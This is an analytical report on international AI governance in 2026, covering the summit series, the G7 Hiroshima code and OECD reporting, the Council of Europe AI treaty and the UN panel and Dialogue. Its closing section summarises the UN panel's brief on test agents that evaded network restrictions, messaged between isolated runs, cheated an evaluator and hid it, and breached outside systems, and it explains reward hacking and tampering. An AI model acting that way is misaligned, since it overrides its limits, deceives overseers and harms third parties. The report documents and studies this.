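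One remedy for this dependence on the host is to remove frontier AI from the host's control. Shortly before the Paris summit, *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) proposed dividing the series into two tracks. Track 1 would be a standing group of governments that deals only with the most advanced AI. Track 2 would be a wider meeting on how AI can serve the public interest, and the host would largely choose its guest list and agenda.

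They suggest four criteria for Track 1, which its members would review from time to time:

- a country's own AI capabilities
- legal authority over the organisations that build the most advanced systems
- a concentration of expert talent
- existing or planned regulation of AI

A country would not necessarily have to meet all four. The memo names sixteen possible members: Australia, Britain, Canada, China, the European Union, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, the United Arab Emirates and the United States. The leading AI companies would also attend, perhaps as observers.

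Track 1 would have considerable power. Its members would set their own agenda, meet between summits, and choose hosts from among themselves two years ahead. They would also make up the steering committee, which could propose guests for Track 2. Velasco and colleagues recommend concentrating any political declarations on Track 1, so a country outside it might have no declaration on frontier AI to sign.

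Their main reason is that a small group can reach concrete results more easily than a large one. They also argue that no other forum deals specifically with the most capable systems, while poorer countries already have a place in UN bodies that discuss AI more generally. A standing group would remember what earlier summits had promised. The fate of the Seoul thresholds, which became clear only after the memo was written, is a good argument for this. Ministers set a deadline, the next host had other interests, and no permanent body existed to ask for the proposals.

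The authors know the process well, but some also have a stake in it. Henry de Zoete led Britain's preparations for Bletchley and was one of its two chief negotiators for Seoul. Two co-authors worked at Google DeepMind, one of the companies that would presumably gain a seat. The long author list also includes several Chinese researchers, and the memo states that not all the authors agree with every recommendation.

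The obvious objection is that states outside Track 1 would lose their say on the dangers of AI, the subject that matters most. Kenya, for example, signed the warning about catastrophic harm at Bletchley and the plan for thresholds in Seoul. Under the proposal, it would discuss the public benefits of AI while sixteen others discussed the dangers. Thirteen of the countries at Bletchley would lose their place in this way, including Brazil, Indonesia, Nigeria and Ukraine. The suggested group has no member from Africa or Latin America, but the EU and five of its member states would hold six of the sixteen seats.

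The criteria produce this result because they measure a country's AI capabilities and ignore its vulnerability to harm from AI. A state with weak hospitals and poorly defended computer networks might suffer most from an engineered disease or a wave of automated attacks, but neither weakness would count towards membership. Velasco and colleagues mention geographical diversity as a consideration, but it is not one of the four criteria. They concede that people might see a selective group as elitist, that a few powerful states could dominate it, and that fair criteria would be hard to agree on. In response, they propose reviewing the criteria, seeking views from poorer countries and keeping in regular contact with the UN, but these measures would not give excluded states a right to see or change drafts.

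The best defence of the proposal is that the states it excludes would lose little. They took part in the main talks in Paris and New Delhi, but the declarations contained nothing on severe risk for them to influence. A small group that published real thresholds might protect Kenya better than another broad declaration would. That assumes the group would publish them. Both developer states would belong to it, and one did not sign the Seoul ministers' statement while the other now rejects global governance of AI. The leaders' group that met at Bletchley and Seoul left the wording on severe risk to a larger meeting.

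A less drastic version would keep the standing group but add some seats for countries highly exposed to the risks, chosen by region, and let all the others comment on drafts. This would answer much of the objection but make the group somewhat larger. The Seoul ministers' meeting, with 27 countries, suggests that the larger size would be manageable.

### Geneva in June 2027

Switzerland will host the fifth summit on 21 and 22 June 2027. The Swiss Federal Council's *AI Summit 2027* (2026) explains that the government prepared the offer with India. President Guy Parmelin announced it in New Delhi. The United Arab Emirates will host the next summit in 2028, according to Swissinfo (2026). Under the two-track proposal, the Emirates could still host but Switzerland could not, because it is not among the sixteen.

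The Swiss government has chosen the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust" and appointed Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the physics laboratory CERN, to lead the preparations. It expects the main event to cost about 6 million Swiss francs. Sponsors may contribute but will have no influence over the agenda or the political results, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). Governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups can take part in a series of preparatory events called the "Road to Geneva".

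The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) names no invited states, no planned declaration and no separate track for frontier AI. It lists two priorities, prosperity for all and the "trustworthy, responsible and safe use" of AI. If "use" covers only finished products, the summit might not discuss cases like the break-in to Australia's Medicare portal by an agent that OpenAI was still testing. The Swiss government has deliberately left the programme open to new developments, so Gianotti could still add the testing of unreleased models.

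## The G7 Hiroshima Process and its Friends Group

The G7 is a group of seven rich democracies (Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan and the United States), and the European Union takes part in its meetings. In 2023 it wrote principles and a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. Japan then opened a Friends Group for governments that wanted to support them. The Friends support texts that the G7 finished before the group existed, whereas the host of each AI summit produced a new text to sign. The United States is the only clear developer state among the seven, so most of the G7 countries build no frontier AI either.

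### Eleven actions for developers

G7 leaders launched the Hiroshima AI Process at their Hiroshima summit in May 2023. Other governments seem to have had little part in the drafting. When digital ministers discussed it by video in September, the participants were G7 members and international organisations, according to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Results of the G7 Digital and Tech Ministers’ Meeting* (2023). On 30 October, the leaders welcomed the finished principles and code of conduct. In the same statement, the G7 (2023) promised to review both texts and asked ministers to consult beyond the group, but by then other governments could influence only later versions.

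The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* offers "voluntary guidance" to developers of "the most advanced AI systems". *Hiroshima AI Process*, a page by the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an American advocacy group, summarizes the code's eleven actions. Developers should identify risks, watch for vulnerabilities after release, secure their systems, adopt risk-management policies, report publicly and share information. The other actions concern the origin of AI-generated content, safety research, the use of AI on global problems, technical standards, and safeguards for the data that goes into models.

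The Hiroshima code of conduct is addressed to developers, so a government that supports it takes on no duty under it. The Center for AI and Digital Policy welcomed the process but urged G7 leaders in June 2025 to turn its principles into enforceable law.

### What Friends receive and owe

The Friends Group launched in Paris on 2 May 2024 with 49 countries and regions, including the G7 members. In *Australia joins Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group*, Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources presented membership as a way to bring in "diverse Indo-Pacific voices". Kenya joined on 14 May and Nigeria later that month, according to *News & Updates* from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications.

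By March 2026 the group had 66 members, counting the EU. Five months earlier, its members were 57 countries and the EU, according to the *Latest Update on the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group and Partners’ Community* (2025) from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. Of those 57 countries, 31 were European, including every EU member state, and 13 were in Asia and the Pacific. Seven were in the Americas, three in Africa (Egypt, Kenya and Nigeria) and three in the Middle East, counting Türkiye. The members included India but not China or Brazil.

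Japan leads the Friends Group but appears to have published no rules on who may join or who approves new members. *AI Diplomacy*, from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes the Friends only as countries and regions that "endorse the spirit of the process".

The Friends' plan for the year from March 2026 best shows the bargain, and every item is voluntary. The Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group (2026) offered workshops on AI governance, seminars run by governments and companies, and courses in Japan at an AI Academy led by the World Bank and the Japanese government. Members could also volunteer for work of their own. Thailand agreed to co-host a workshop, and Singapore offered to work with Japan to compare the code with Southeast Asian guidance on AI. Some companies listed what they already did, such as Autodesk's free software for students. SaferAI, a European non-profit, planned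 a workshop on large-scale risks from frontier AI, the only event in the plan devoted to them.

The AI Academy courses come closest to a club good, since they are for members of the group. Another benefit was not limited to members. Around the March meeting, Japan invited AI officials from seven countries to spend a week visiting companies and talking with Japanese officials (Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Visit Program to Japan for AI Policy Officials from the Global South*, 2026). One of the seven was Brazil, which attended the Friends' meeting only as an observer. The plan contains nothing about access to unreleased models or early warning of incidents.

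Many Friends skipped the March meeting in Tokyo because they had so little to gain or lose. Only 34 of the 66 took part, nine of them at ministerial level, according to *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting* (Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, 2026).

Friends apparently cannot amend the code. *Documents of Achievement*, from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, promises updates "as necessary" and mentions "multi-stakeholder consultation", but does not give Friends a vote or the right to see drafts. Friends therefore endorse the code, but take part as partner states only in the workshops and training.

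### Who has reported to the OECD

In March 2024 the G7 asked the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, to find ways to monitor how developers apply the code. After a pilot with 20 organisations, the OECD opened a reporting framework in February 2025. Participants answered 39 questions, including how they test for risks, handle incidents and assign responsibility. The OECD checked that an organisation was in an eligible country, had answered every question and had supplied working links, but it did not check whether the answers were true.

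The OECD launched a simpler version on 28 May 2026 (OECD, 2026). It separates the questions for model developers from those for companies that build on or use the models, and it takes account of AI agents. By the end of November the OECD had published 60 reports from 44 organisations. The table shows the number of reports by country and year of publication.

| Country | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
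| Japan | 9 | 8 |
| United States | 7 | 7 |
| France | 0 | 10 |
| Canada | 2 | 4 |
| Germany | 2 | 1 |
| South Korea | 1 | 2 |
| India | 1 | 1 |
| Romania | 1 | 1 |
| Denmark | 1 | 0 |
| Israel | 1 | 0 |
| Luxembourg | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 25 | 35 |

Fifty of the sixty reports came from G7 countries, though none came from Britain or Italy. All ten French reports date from the year France chaired the G7 and hosted the launch of the new version, so a government's recruiting at home may matter more than membership of the Friends Group. No organisation in Africa, Latin America or Southeast Asia has reported.

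Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have all filed reports, but Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers have not. Many of the other reports have little to do with frontier AI, since they come from organisations including a Korean school and the Paris transport operator. The rules for the pilot of the new version required a report every twelve months, but nine organisations that reported in 2025, including Amazon and SoftBank, had not filed again by the end of November. Fewer than half of the more than 50 organisations that had pledged in May to use the new version had done so, and Mistral AI was among those that had not.

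*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) examined the first 24 reports, surveyed 110 people and interviewed some of those involved. It found most answers general and hard to verify. Companies described safety tests but rarely gave error rates or scores, and most did not separate what they already did from what they planned. Some leading developers mainly pointed readers to documents on their own websites, which the companies can change at any time. The study also found that writing a report helped companies spot gaps and settle who was responsible for what. Its publisher, Brookings, receives money from Google, Microsoft and Amazon, and one of the researchers had moved to Amazon's cloud business by the time it came out. Those ties would give the researchers more reason to praise the reports than to criticise them.

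Their most awkward finding for the Friends Group is that membership did not make a country's organisations eligible to report. An organisation could report only if its country belonged to the OECD or to the Global Partnership on AI, a related group of governments, or had adopted the OECD's recommendation on AI. This excluded organisations in 13 Friends' countries, including Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and the United Arab Emirates, although the position of three EU states on the list was uncertain. A government could support the code while its companies had no way to show that they followed it. OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* still contained a location requirement. The OECD's current description doesn't mention one, so the rule may have changed, but no organisation from the 13 countries has reported yet.

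### Partner countries at Evian

The G7 also invites non-member countries to its annual summit. France invited India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt to the Evian summit of 15 to 17 June 2026, and all but Brazil belong to the Friends Group.

*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that France involved the five partners "throughout the discussions", but does not say on which questions France consulted them. The talks on AI covered child safety, supply chains, infrastructure and the sharing of information about incidents. The partners may have had a say on any of these, and a say on incident sharing would have been the most useful to a country in Australia's position. Executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral AI and Salesforce joined the leaders at a working lunch on regulation, networks and AI infrastructure.

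The leaders did not mention the Hiroshima Process in their texts from Evian, although the OECD had relaunched its reporting framework less than three weeks earlier. Four members of the Friends Group attended the summit with the G7 countries, which wrote the code, but the G7 countries do not seem to have used the meeting to discuss revising it.

At the Evian summit, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a different coalition, led by the United States, to protect against the risks of AI. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, reportedly agreed that the United States could lead it, which is weaker than asking it to. This account comes from BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*, which relied on a CNBC report. It does not specify members, duties or a decision rule. The timing was odd, because Washington had barred foreigners from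 Anthropic's newest models three days before the summit began.

In Ottawa that same week, policy advisers discussed a coalition of middle powers without the United States or China, perhaps led by Canada. They could build on Carney's speech at Davos, where he had called on middle powers to work together. But one adviser told the meeting that if Carney called for a pause in AI development, "nothing would happen", because Canada lacked the chips to give the call any force. Another participant reported that employees of American AI companies distrusted their own government and wanted middle powers to step in. That claim is hard to assess because the event's rules did not allow BetaKit to name the speakers. Another meeting on AI followed in Paris in November.

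### Speed against a say in the text

The G7 took a little over five months from launching the process to agreeing on a code. Two days later, 28 countries signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned more strongly of catastrophic harm but made far fewer commitments that anyone could check. This supports the case for a small drafting group, but the comparison is imperfect because the G7 members are close partners, could build on the OECD's existing AI principles, and were writing voluntary guidance for companies instead of duties for themselves. The next step was slow despite the group's small size, with almost eleven months passing between the G7's request for monitoring tools and the launch of the questionnaire.

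Others complain that the Friends support rules they had no part in writing. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, sees this as a general pattern, in which only a few states take part continuously in the most important forums. The harm is small for now, because a Friend can ignore the code without penalty, but it would grow if governments began to attach consequences to the code. Bogen and colleagues suggest, for example, that governments could count a good report in a company's favour when they award contracts. A Kenyan company could then lose a contract because it lacked a report that it had not been allowed to file. Bogen and colleagues also want the OECD to admit companies from all the Friends' countries, which would have to happen before governments considered reports in awarding contracts.

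States outside the G7 might also have improved the text. Australia is a Friend, and OpenAI belongs to the group's associated community of companies and organisations, yet Australia received no prompt warning about the Medicare breach. A government that expected to be affected by such incidents might have pressed for a firm duty to notify the state concerned. The Friends had no chance to ask for one, though the seven might have refused, since two of them are home to leading laboratories.

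The G7 could send the Friends Group a draft of the code's next revision, allow a few months for comments and still take the final decision alone. The delay would matter little, because CAIDP's timeline, which runs to March 2026, shows no revision since 2023.

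## The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Hiroshima code is voluntary, but the Council of Europe has written an AI treaty that will bind the states that ratify it. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 European states, larger than the European Union and separate from it. It describes its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law as the first legally binding international treaty on AI. Eleven non-member states, including the United States, helped write the treaty, and others may join later if the existing parties agree. The treaty covers all kinds of AI and has no special rules for frontier models.

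### Drafting and signatures

The negotiations ran from June 2022 to March 2024, according to the European Commission (2025). The Committee of Ministers, the Council of Europe's governing body, opened them to the EU and to interested states that shared the organisation's "values and aims". The Council of Europe's (2024) explanatory report on the treaty lists eleven such states that took part: seven from the Americas (the United States, Canada, Mexico, Costa Rica, Peru, Argentina and Uruguay), plus Australia, Japan, Israel and the Holy See. Sixty-eight representatives of civil society and industry took part as observers. China, India and the African states were absent, and it is unclear whether any of them asked to take part.

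The treaty opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. Twenty states and the EU had signed by 23 October 2026, according to the Dutch government's treaty database (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*). Fifteen of the states belong to the Council of Europe, and the others are Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. Australia and five other non-members that helped draft the treaty had not signed. Only the EU had ratified it, at a ministerial meeting in Chișinău on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe (2026)).

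The convention is therefore not in force in December 2026. The treaty text (Council of Europe (2024)) requires five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, and then a wait of three to four months. Even if four more governments had ratified the day after the database's October count, the treaty could not have taken effect before February 2027. The EU, the United States, Canada, Japan and Uruguay are not members of the Council of Europe, so their ratifications count towards the five but not the three. None of the EU's 27 states has signed separately, so the three will probably have to come from countries such as Norway, Switzerland, Ukraine and Britain.

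Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) presents international lawyer Mujib Jimoh's explanation for the delay. He calls the convention "expressive hard law", meaning that it is binding in form but for now works mainly as a signal. A government gets credit for supporting the treaty when it signs, while ratification may require a vote in parliament and changes to national law. Governments may also be wary of the common expectations the parties would develop once the treaty was in force. A signature still has some legal effect, since the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires signatories not to defeat a treaty's purpose before they ratify it.

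North Macedonia, which signed in May 2026, fits this account. Its justice minister said the government would first analyse the treaty and align national law with it, according to Meta.mk's *Македонија ја потпиша Рамковната конвенција на Советот на Европа за вештачка интелигенција*.

The large number of participants does not explain the delay well. Fifty-seven states and the EU agreed on a text in under two years, and the convention needs only five ratifications to enter into force.

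### How a new state can join

The 46 members and the eleven states that helped with the drafting can join without anyone's permission. Any other state needs an invitation, which the Committee of Ministers can issue only once the treaty is in force. A note by the organisation's treaty office (Council of Europe (2025)) describes the procedure:

1. The state normally writes to the Secretary General to ask for an invitation.
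2. The secretariat consults all 46 members, whether or not they have ratified, and any parties from outside the organisation.
3. The parties must agree unanimously, and the Committee of Ministers must approve the invitation by a two-thirds majority.
4. The state has five years to take up the invitation. After it deposits its instrument of accession, the treaty binds it within three to four months.

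Any state may ask to join the convention, whose preamble refers to a "globally applicable legal framework", but Kenya, for example, cannot join today. Once the treaty is in force, a single party could keep Kenya out without giving a reason, and each new party adds another veto. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, by comparison, is open to any state that wants to accede.

The veto lets the parties refuse a government that might use its seat to weaken human rights standards. It also means that both developer states, the United States and China, are unlikely ever to belong. If the United States ratified, it could block China, and several European governments might block China regardless.

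### The Conference of the Parties

Once the treaty is in force, each party will have a seat in a Conference of the Parties. The Conference must adopt its rules of procedure by consensus within twelve months. The treaty does not say how the Conference will take decisions after that. The first parties will therefore choose between consensus and some form of majority voting, and each can veto the choice. This gives outside states such as Japan and Canada a reason to ratify early.

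The Conference can recommend how to interpret the treaty, discuss new technology, hold public hearings and help to settle disputes. Its recommendations are not binding, but according to the explanatory report, parties are expected to consider them in good faith. The Conference has no fixed timetable. The Secretary General calls a meeting when necessary, and must do so if a majority of the parties, or the Committee of Ministers, asks for one.

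Each party must report to the Conference within two years of joining, and periodically after that, on how it applies the treaty to public bodies and companies. It must also have an independent body to oversee compliance, which may be an existing regulator. Parties from outside the Council of Europe pay a share of the Conference's costs. In return they get a seat, information from other parties and some influence over how the treaty develops, but the treaty doesn't give any party access to AI models.

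Parties outside the Council of Europe have less say over amendments. The Committee of Ministers, where they have no seat, must approve an amendment before it goes to the parties, and every party must then accept it. Japan could therefore block a change that the Europeans wanted, but any change it proposed would need the Committee's approval. The negotiators chose unanimity so that all parties would participate equally and the treaty would develop uniformly. They intended the procedure mainly for minor changes. The preamble also refers to possible further instruments on specific issues, so a group of parties could in principle write a separate agreement on frontier AI.

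### The choice on private companies

Every party must apply the convention to public authorities and to companies working on their behalf. For other companies, a party can either apply the convention's principles and duties directly or take "other appropriate measures" that serve the convention's purpose. It must declare its choice when it signs or joins, and may change it later. According to the explanatory report, the other measures can be voluntary, so a government could try to meet its obligation with something like the Hiroshima code.

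The negotiators justified this flexibility by citing the variety of legal systems among the parties. They also expected parties that chose other measures to change their approach as their regulation of companies developed. Critics included the Council of Europe's own Parliamentary Assembly (PACE), which is made up of members of national parliaments and had always wanted the treaty to cover private actors. PACE regretted that the draft covered companies less fully than public bodies, according to Digital Watch's *Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe calls for comprehensive application*. CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty* reports that PACE accepted the need to accommodate different legal and political traditions, but urged member states to apply the treaty fully to companies when they ratified.

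The explanatory report does not attribute this choice to any state. It may have been a concession to secure American participation, since most frontier developers are American, but some Europeans wanted the flexibility too. The Dutch database lists only three declarations. Norway will apply the treaty's duties to companies directly, and the EU will do so through its AI Act. Ukraine, a member of the Council of Europe, chose other measures, and North Macedonia's justice minister praised the flexibility. Stoyanova's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* links the treaty's coverage of companies to its origins as a Council of Europe treaty, which suggests that the Council setting influenced the choice more than the United States did.

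The treaty also makes a concession to federal states. The American government, for example, could reserve the right to apply the treaty only within its constitutional powers. On matters that belong to the individual states, it would merely have to inform them and encourage them to act. The negotiators wanted as many countries as possible to join, and the Council of Europe's Convention on Cybercrime already had a similar clause.

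The best argument for these concessions is that a stricter treaty without the United States would have had little power over the companies that build frontier AI. The United States signed on the first day, but the other states have gained little else from the concessions so far. It has not ratified the treaty, and the Trump administration's rejection of global AI governance makes ratification unlikely for now. Even if the United States ratified, it could rely on voluntary measures and withdraw with three to four months' notice.

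### Security, defence and research

A party does not have to apply the convention to activities that protect its national security, whether an agency or a private contractor carries them out. Such activities must still respect international law, including human rights law, and the party's democratic institutions. The negotiators pointed out that many human rights treaties already cover national security. They also kept "dual-use" systems within the convention when the intended use is unrelated to national security. The Parliamentary Assembly had proposed tighter limits on the exemption, according to CAIDP, whose founder, Marc Rotenberg, took part in the drafting (Rotenberg, 2025, in *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*).

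The treaty does not cover national defence. The negotiators took the wording of this exclusion from the Council of Europe's founding statute, which excludes defence from all the Council's work, so American pressure is not needed to explain it.

The security exemption matters for frontier AI because governments increasingly treat the most capable models as a security issue. The US government cited national security when it restricted Claude Fable 5 in June. A party to the convention could exempt its own work on AI for hacking on the same grounds, even though that work is among the most likely to cause severe harm.

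The treaty also exempts research and development on systems "not yet made available for use", unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. It does not define "made available", so governments could disagree about whether the treaty applies to a powerful model that a company uses internally for months before releasing it.

### What would reach a frontier developer

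The convention places duties on states, so those duties would apply to a developer only through national law or other government measures. The table assumes that a party has chosen to apply the treaty fully to companies.

| Subject | What a developer could face | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Duties to assess and reduce risks, keep records, and test a system before release and after major changes | Testing is needed only "where appropriate" |
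| Reliability | Requirements on quality and security | Governments need only promote reliability, "as appropriate" |
| Human oversight | Built-in limits that a system cannot override | Only the explanatory report mentions these, as an example for systems that affect people's rights |
| Complaints | Duties to document systems and give affected people enough information to challenge decisions | Applies only if a system could significantly affect human rights |
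| Bans | A ban or moratorium on certain uses | Each government decides for itself, and the clause does not mention training |

The convention's focus on human rights leaves room for addressing severe risks. An engineered disease that killed thousands of people would affect the right to life, and a government could use the risk-management duty to demand tests for that danger. The explanatory report also suggests giving independent auditors access to parts of a system. But the treaty does not require governments to do either. It does not list dangerous capabilities, set a threshold at which a developer must stop, or provide for international inspectors. The ministers' statement in Seoul was much more specific about severe risks, but it was not binding.

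If Australia and the United States had both been parties to the convention, the United States would have had some duty to warn Australia about the Medicare breach. The convention requires parties to exchange relevant information about risks to human rights, including risks that arise in research and in companies. Its research exemption probably would not have covered OpenAI's agent, which was still experimental but broke into a live government server and could have threatened people's privacy. But the duty to exchange information applies only "as appropriate", has no deadline, and does not require a company to tell its government anything, so OpenAI could have taken just as long to report the breach.

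The EU's ratification changes little for developers that sell in Europe, because the EU will implement the convention through the AI Act, which they already have to follow. The European Parliament approved the ratification by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to Sud.ua's *Європа вводить обов’язкові правила для державних органів щодо штучного інтелекту*. The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance* reports that Parliament later passed a resolution calling for an international agreement on technologies that affect global security, modelled on nuclear non-proliferation. Most of its members evidently think more is needed than the convention.

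## The UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue

Kenya cannot yet join the Council of Europe's AI convention, but it has been included in the United Nations' work on AI from the start. In August 2025 the General Assembly, where each of the 193 member states has one vote, created two AI bodies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who assess the evidence. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting at which governments discuss AI with companies, researchers and civil society groups. Neither body can make binding rules.

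### Resolution 79/325

The panel and the Dialogue both originate in the Global Digital Compact, which UN members agreed to in September 2024. The UN General Assembly set out their rules in *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), usually called resolution 79/325, which it adopted without a vote.

The Secretary-General finds candidates for the panel through an open call, considers government nominees, and submits a list of 40 names to the General Assembly. He must balance the list by region and gender and include people from countries at different levels of technological development, but no region has a fixed number of seats. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees cannot serve. Candidates must disclose any conflicts of interest.

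More than 2,600 people were candidates for the first panel, António Guterres said in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*. Two UN agencies and the UN's office for digital technology reviewed them. The 40 members come from 37 countries, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026), so three countries must have two members each. The United States and China can hold at most four of the 40 seats between them, although their companies develop almost all the leading models.

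The panel publishes one report a year, plus shorter briefs on particular subjects. It analyses existing research and has no mandate to test models. Its reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the panel can describe options but not tell governments which to choose.

Both bodies must also keep to civilian AI. In June 2025, a UN General Assembly draft used the words "non-military domain" only to describe the earlier Compact, but by July negotiators had applied the limit to the panel and the Dialogue. The panel may therefore study a company's agent that breaks into a server, but not an army's use of the same model.

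The Assembly provided no new money. Existing UN staff do the secretariat's work, and delegates from poorer countries depend on donors for travel support. Panel members serve until February 2029, but the Dialogue's future is less certain. The resolution provides for annual meetings but sets locations for only the first two. The Assembly may reconsider both bodies in the session that begins in September 2027.

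### The vote on the forty experts

The United States had let the resolution pass without a vote, but it demanded a recorded vote on the panel's members on 12 February 2026. The Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to two, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 member states did not vote.

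The American representative called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. She also objected to the "nontransparent" way the UN had chosen the experts and said her government would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence, the Inquirer reported. Her objection did not affect the appointments, because no state has a veto in the Assembly.

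Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the expert Russia had nominated, saying he helped manage a large state-owned bank. The Assembly voted on the list as a whole, so Ukraine could not reject one name and accept the other 39. Britain asked the panel to publish its procedures for handling evidence and disagreement. China wanted it to treat capacity-building, meaning help for countries that lack AI skills and equipment, as a core issue.

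Governments appoint the panel's experts but cannot edit their findings. Tony Oweke, a former AI negotiator for a bloc of 134 developing countries, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments need assessments that take account of political realities, but scientists need freedom from political influence to be credible. Governments approve the summaries of the UN climate panel's reports line by line. The AI panel's reports don't go through that process, so the panel can work faster, but governments can more easily disown findings they dislike.

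### Two days in Geneva

The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Estimates of attendance differ. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, with delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an analysis by three legal scholars, reports more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states. By either count, more than twenty UN members apparently sent nobody.

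The organisers had spent six months consulting governments, companies and other groups, and had received over 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, and most of the others put safety first, according to IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026).

The United States took part despite its vote in February, but at a low level. Tanner and colleagues report that Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office, spoke about adoption, economic growth and protecting liberty. The EU's representative warned against a race to the bottom and stressed the need for independent science.

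China and the developing countries spoke together as the Group of 77 and China. In February the group had called for international frameworks that gave developing countries a fair part in shaping AI governance. According to EJIL: Talk!, the group's statement in Geneva did not contain the words "human rights", "dignity" or "freedom", and Japan's did not mention human rights either. The EU, Australia and Uruguay all referred to human rights law. Uruguay had spoken for the group in February, so the group's joint statements evidently leave out some differences among its members.

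Scholars at EJIL: Talk! saw the best chance of commitments on access to technology. They found much less in the statements about which forum should stop AI development from endangering peace and security. By access, the delegates meant computing power, data and skills, and not mainly the testing of unreleased models.

Guterres proposed a child safety pledge, guaranteed access to AI for developing countries, and renewable power for all AI data centres by 2030. The meeting also produced a plan for a "Dialogue of Dialogues", which would connect existing initiatives without creating a global regulator and let smaller groups of countries move ahead on subjects that interested them. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) reports that Costa Rica suggested "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027, meaning just enough common ground for different national rules to work together.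 Chatham House thinks states could start with shared terms, comparable risk categories and compatible incident reports.

The outcome of the Dialogue was a summary by its two co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, rather than a formal decision, so governments did not have to negotiate or sign it. The co-chairs saw four areas of "emerging convergence", according to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Two of these, which few governments would dispute, were that AI holds promise for development if countries weigh its opportunities against its risks, and that gaps in computing power, data and skills still determine which countries can develop and govern AI.

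The second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, could go a little further than the first, because its co-chairs must hold talks among governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for AI governance. These understandings will contribute to the Assembly's review of the Global Digital Compact.

### The panel's brief on loss of control

The panel had presented a preliminary report in Geneva. According to The Citizen's *UN report highlights opportunities, risks and governance dilemmas of AI*, it found that most countries lack the expertise to assess frontier models or take a meaningful part in governing them. The panel's first brief, of 21 September 2026, was about the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face.

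*AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, summarises incidents between May and July in which AI agents acted without a human directing the individual steps. During cybersecurity training and tests, the agents got round network restrictions and exchanged messages between runs that OpenAI had meant to keep separate. They also cheated an evaluator, tried to hide it, and compromised parts of both companies' systems.

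The panel defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs it, named three conditions that could lead to loss of control: a goal that conflicts with what people intended, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. He said in the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) that all three had come together in a real system. In that case, agents that OpenAI was still testing broke into the systems of real companies.

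The incident showed that basic cybersecurity was poor, but the panel is more worried about how agents are trained. Developers reward an agent for a high score, and the agent may learn to get it by exploiting a flaw in the task (reward hacking) or by interfering with the scoring (reward tampering). Better security would make such an agent easier to contain but would not change its goals. The panel warned that more capable agents may find more loopholes and hide their actions better, so safeguards designed today may fail against them.

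The panel did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when it might happen. It also made no recommendations, though it reviewed practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity, such as incident reporting and independent scrutiny. Its most useful point for outside states is that reporting matters because failures can cross borders and no single company or country sees enough incidents to identify every pattern.

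The panel depends heavily on others for its evidence. Its brief drew on disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face, wider research, and an investigation by METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models. The panel had no right to be told about the Medicare breach, which OpenAI had already reported to Australia but which became public only two days after the brief.

### The proposal for a shared evaluation framework

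Six months before the Geneva meeting, two researchers at New York University's Center on International Cooperation proposed a more ambitious use for the Dialogue. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) recommended that governments negotiate a Global AI Governance Roadmap over the first two Dialogues, with six annexes on subjects including access to computing power and the use of AI by public bodies.

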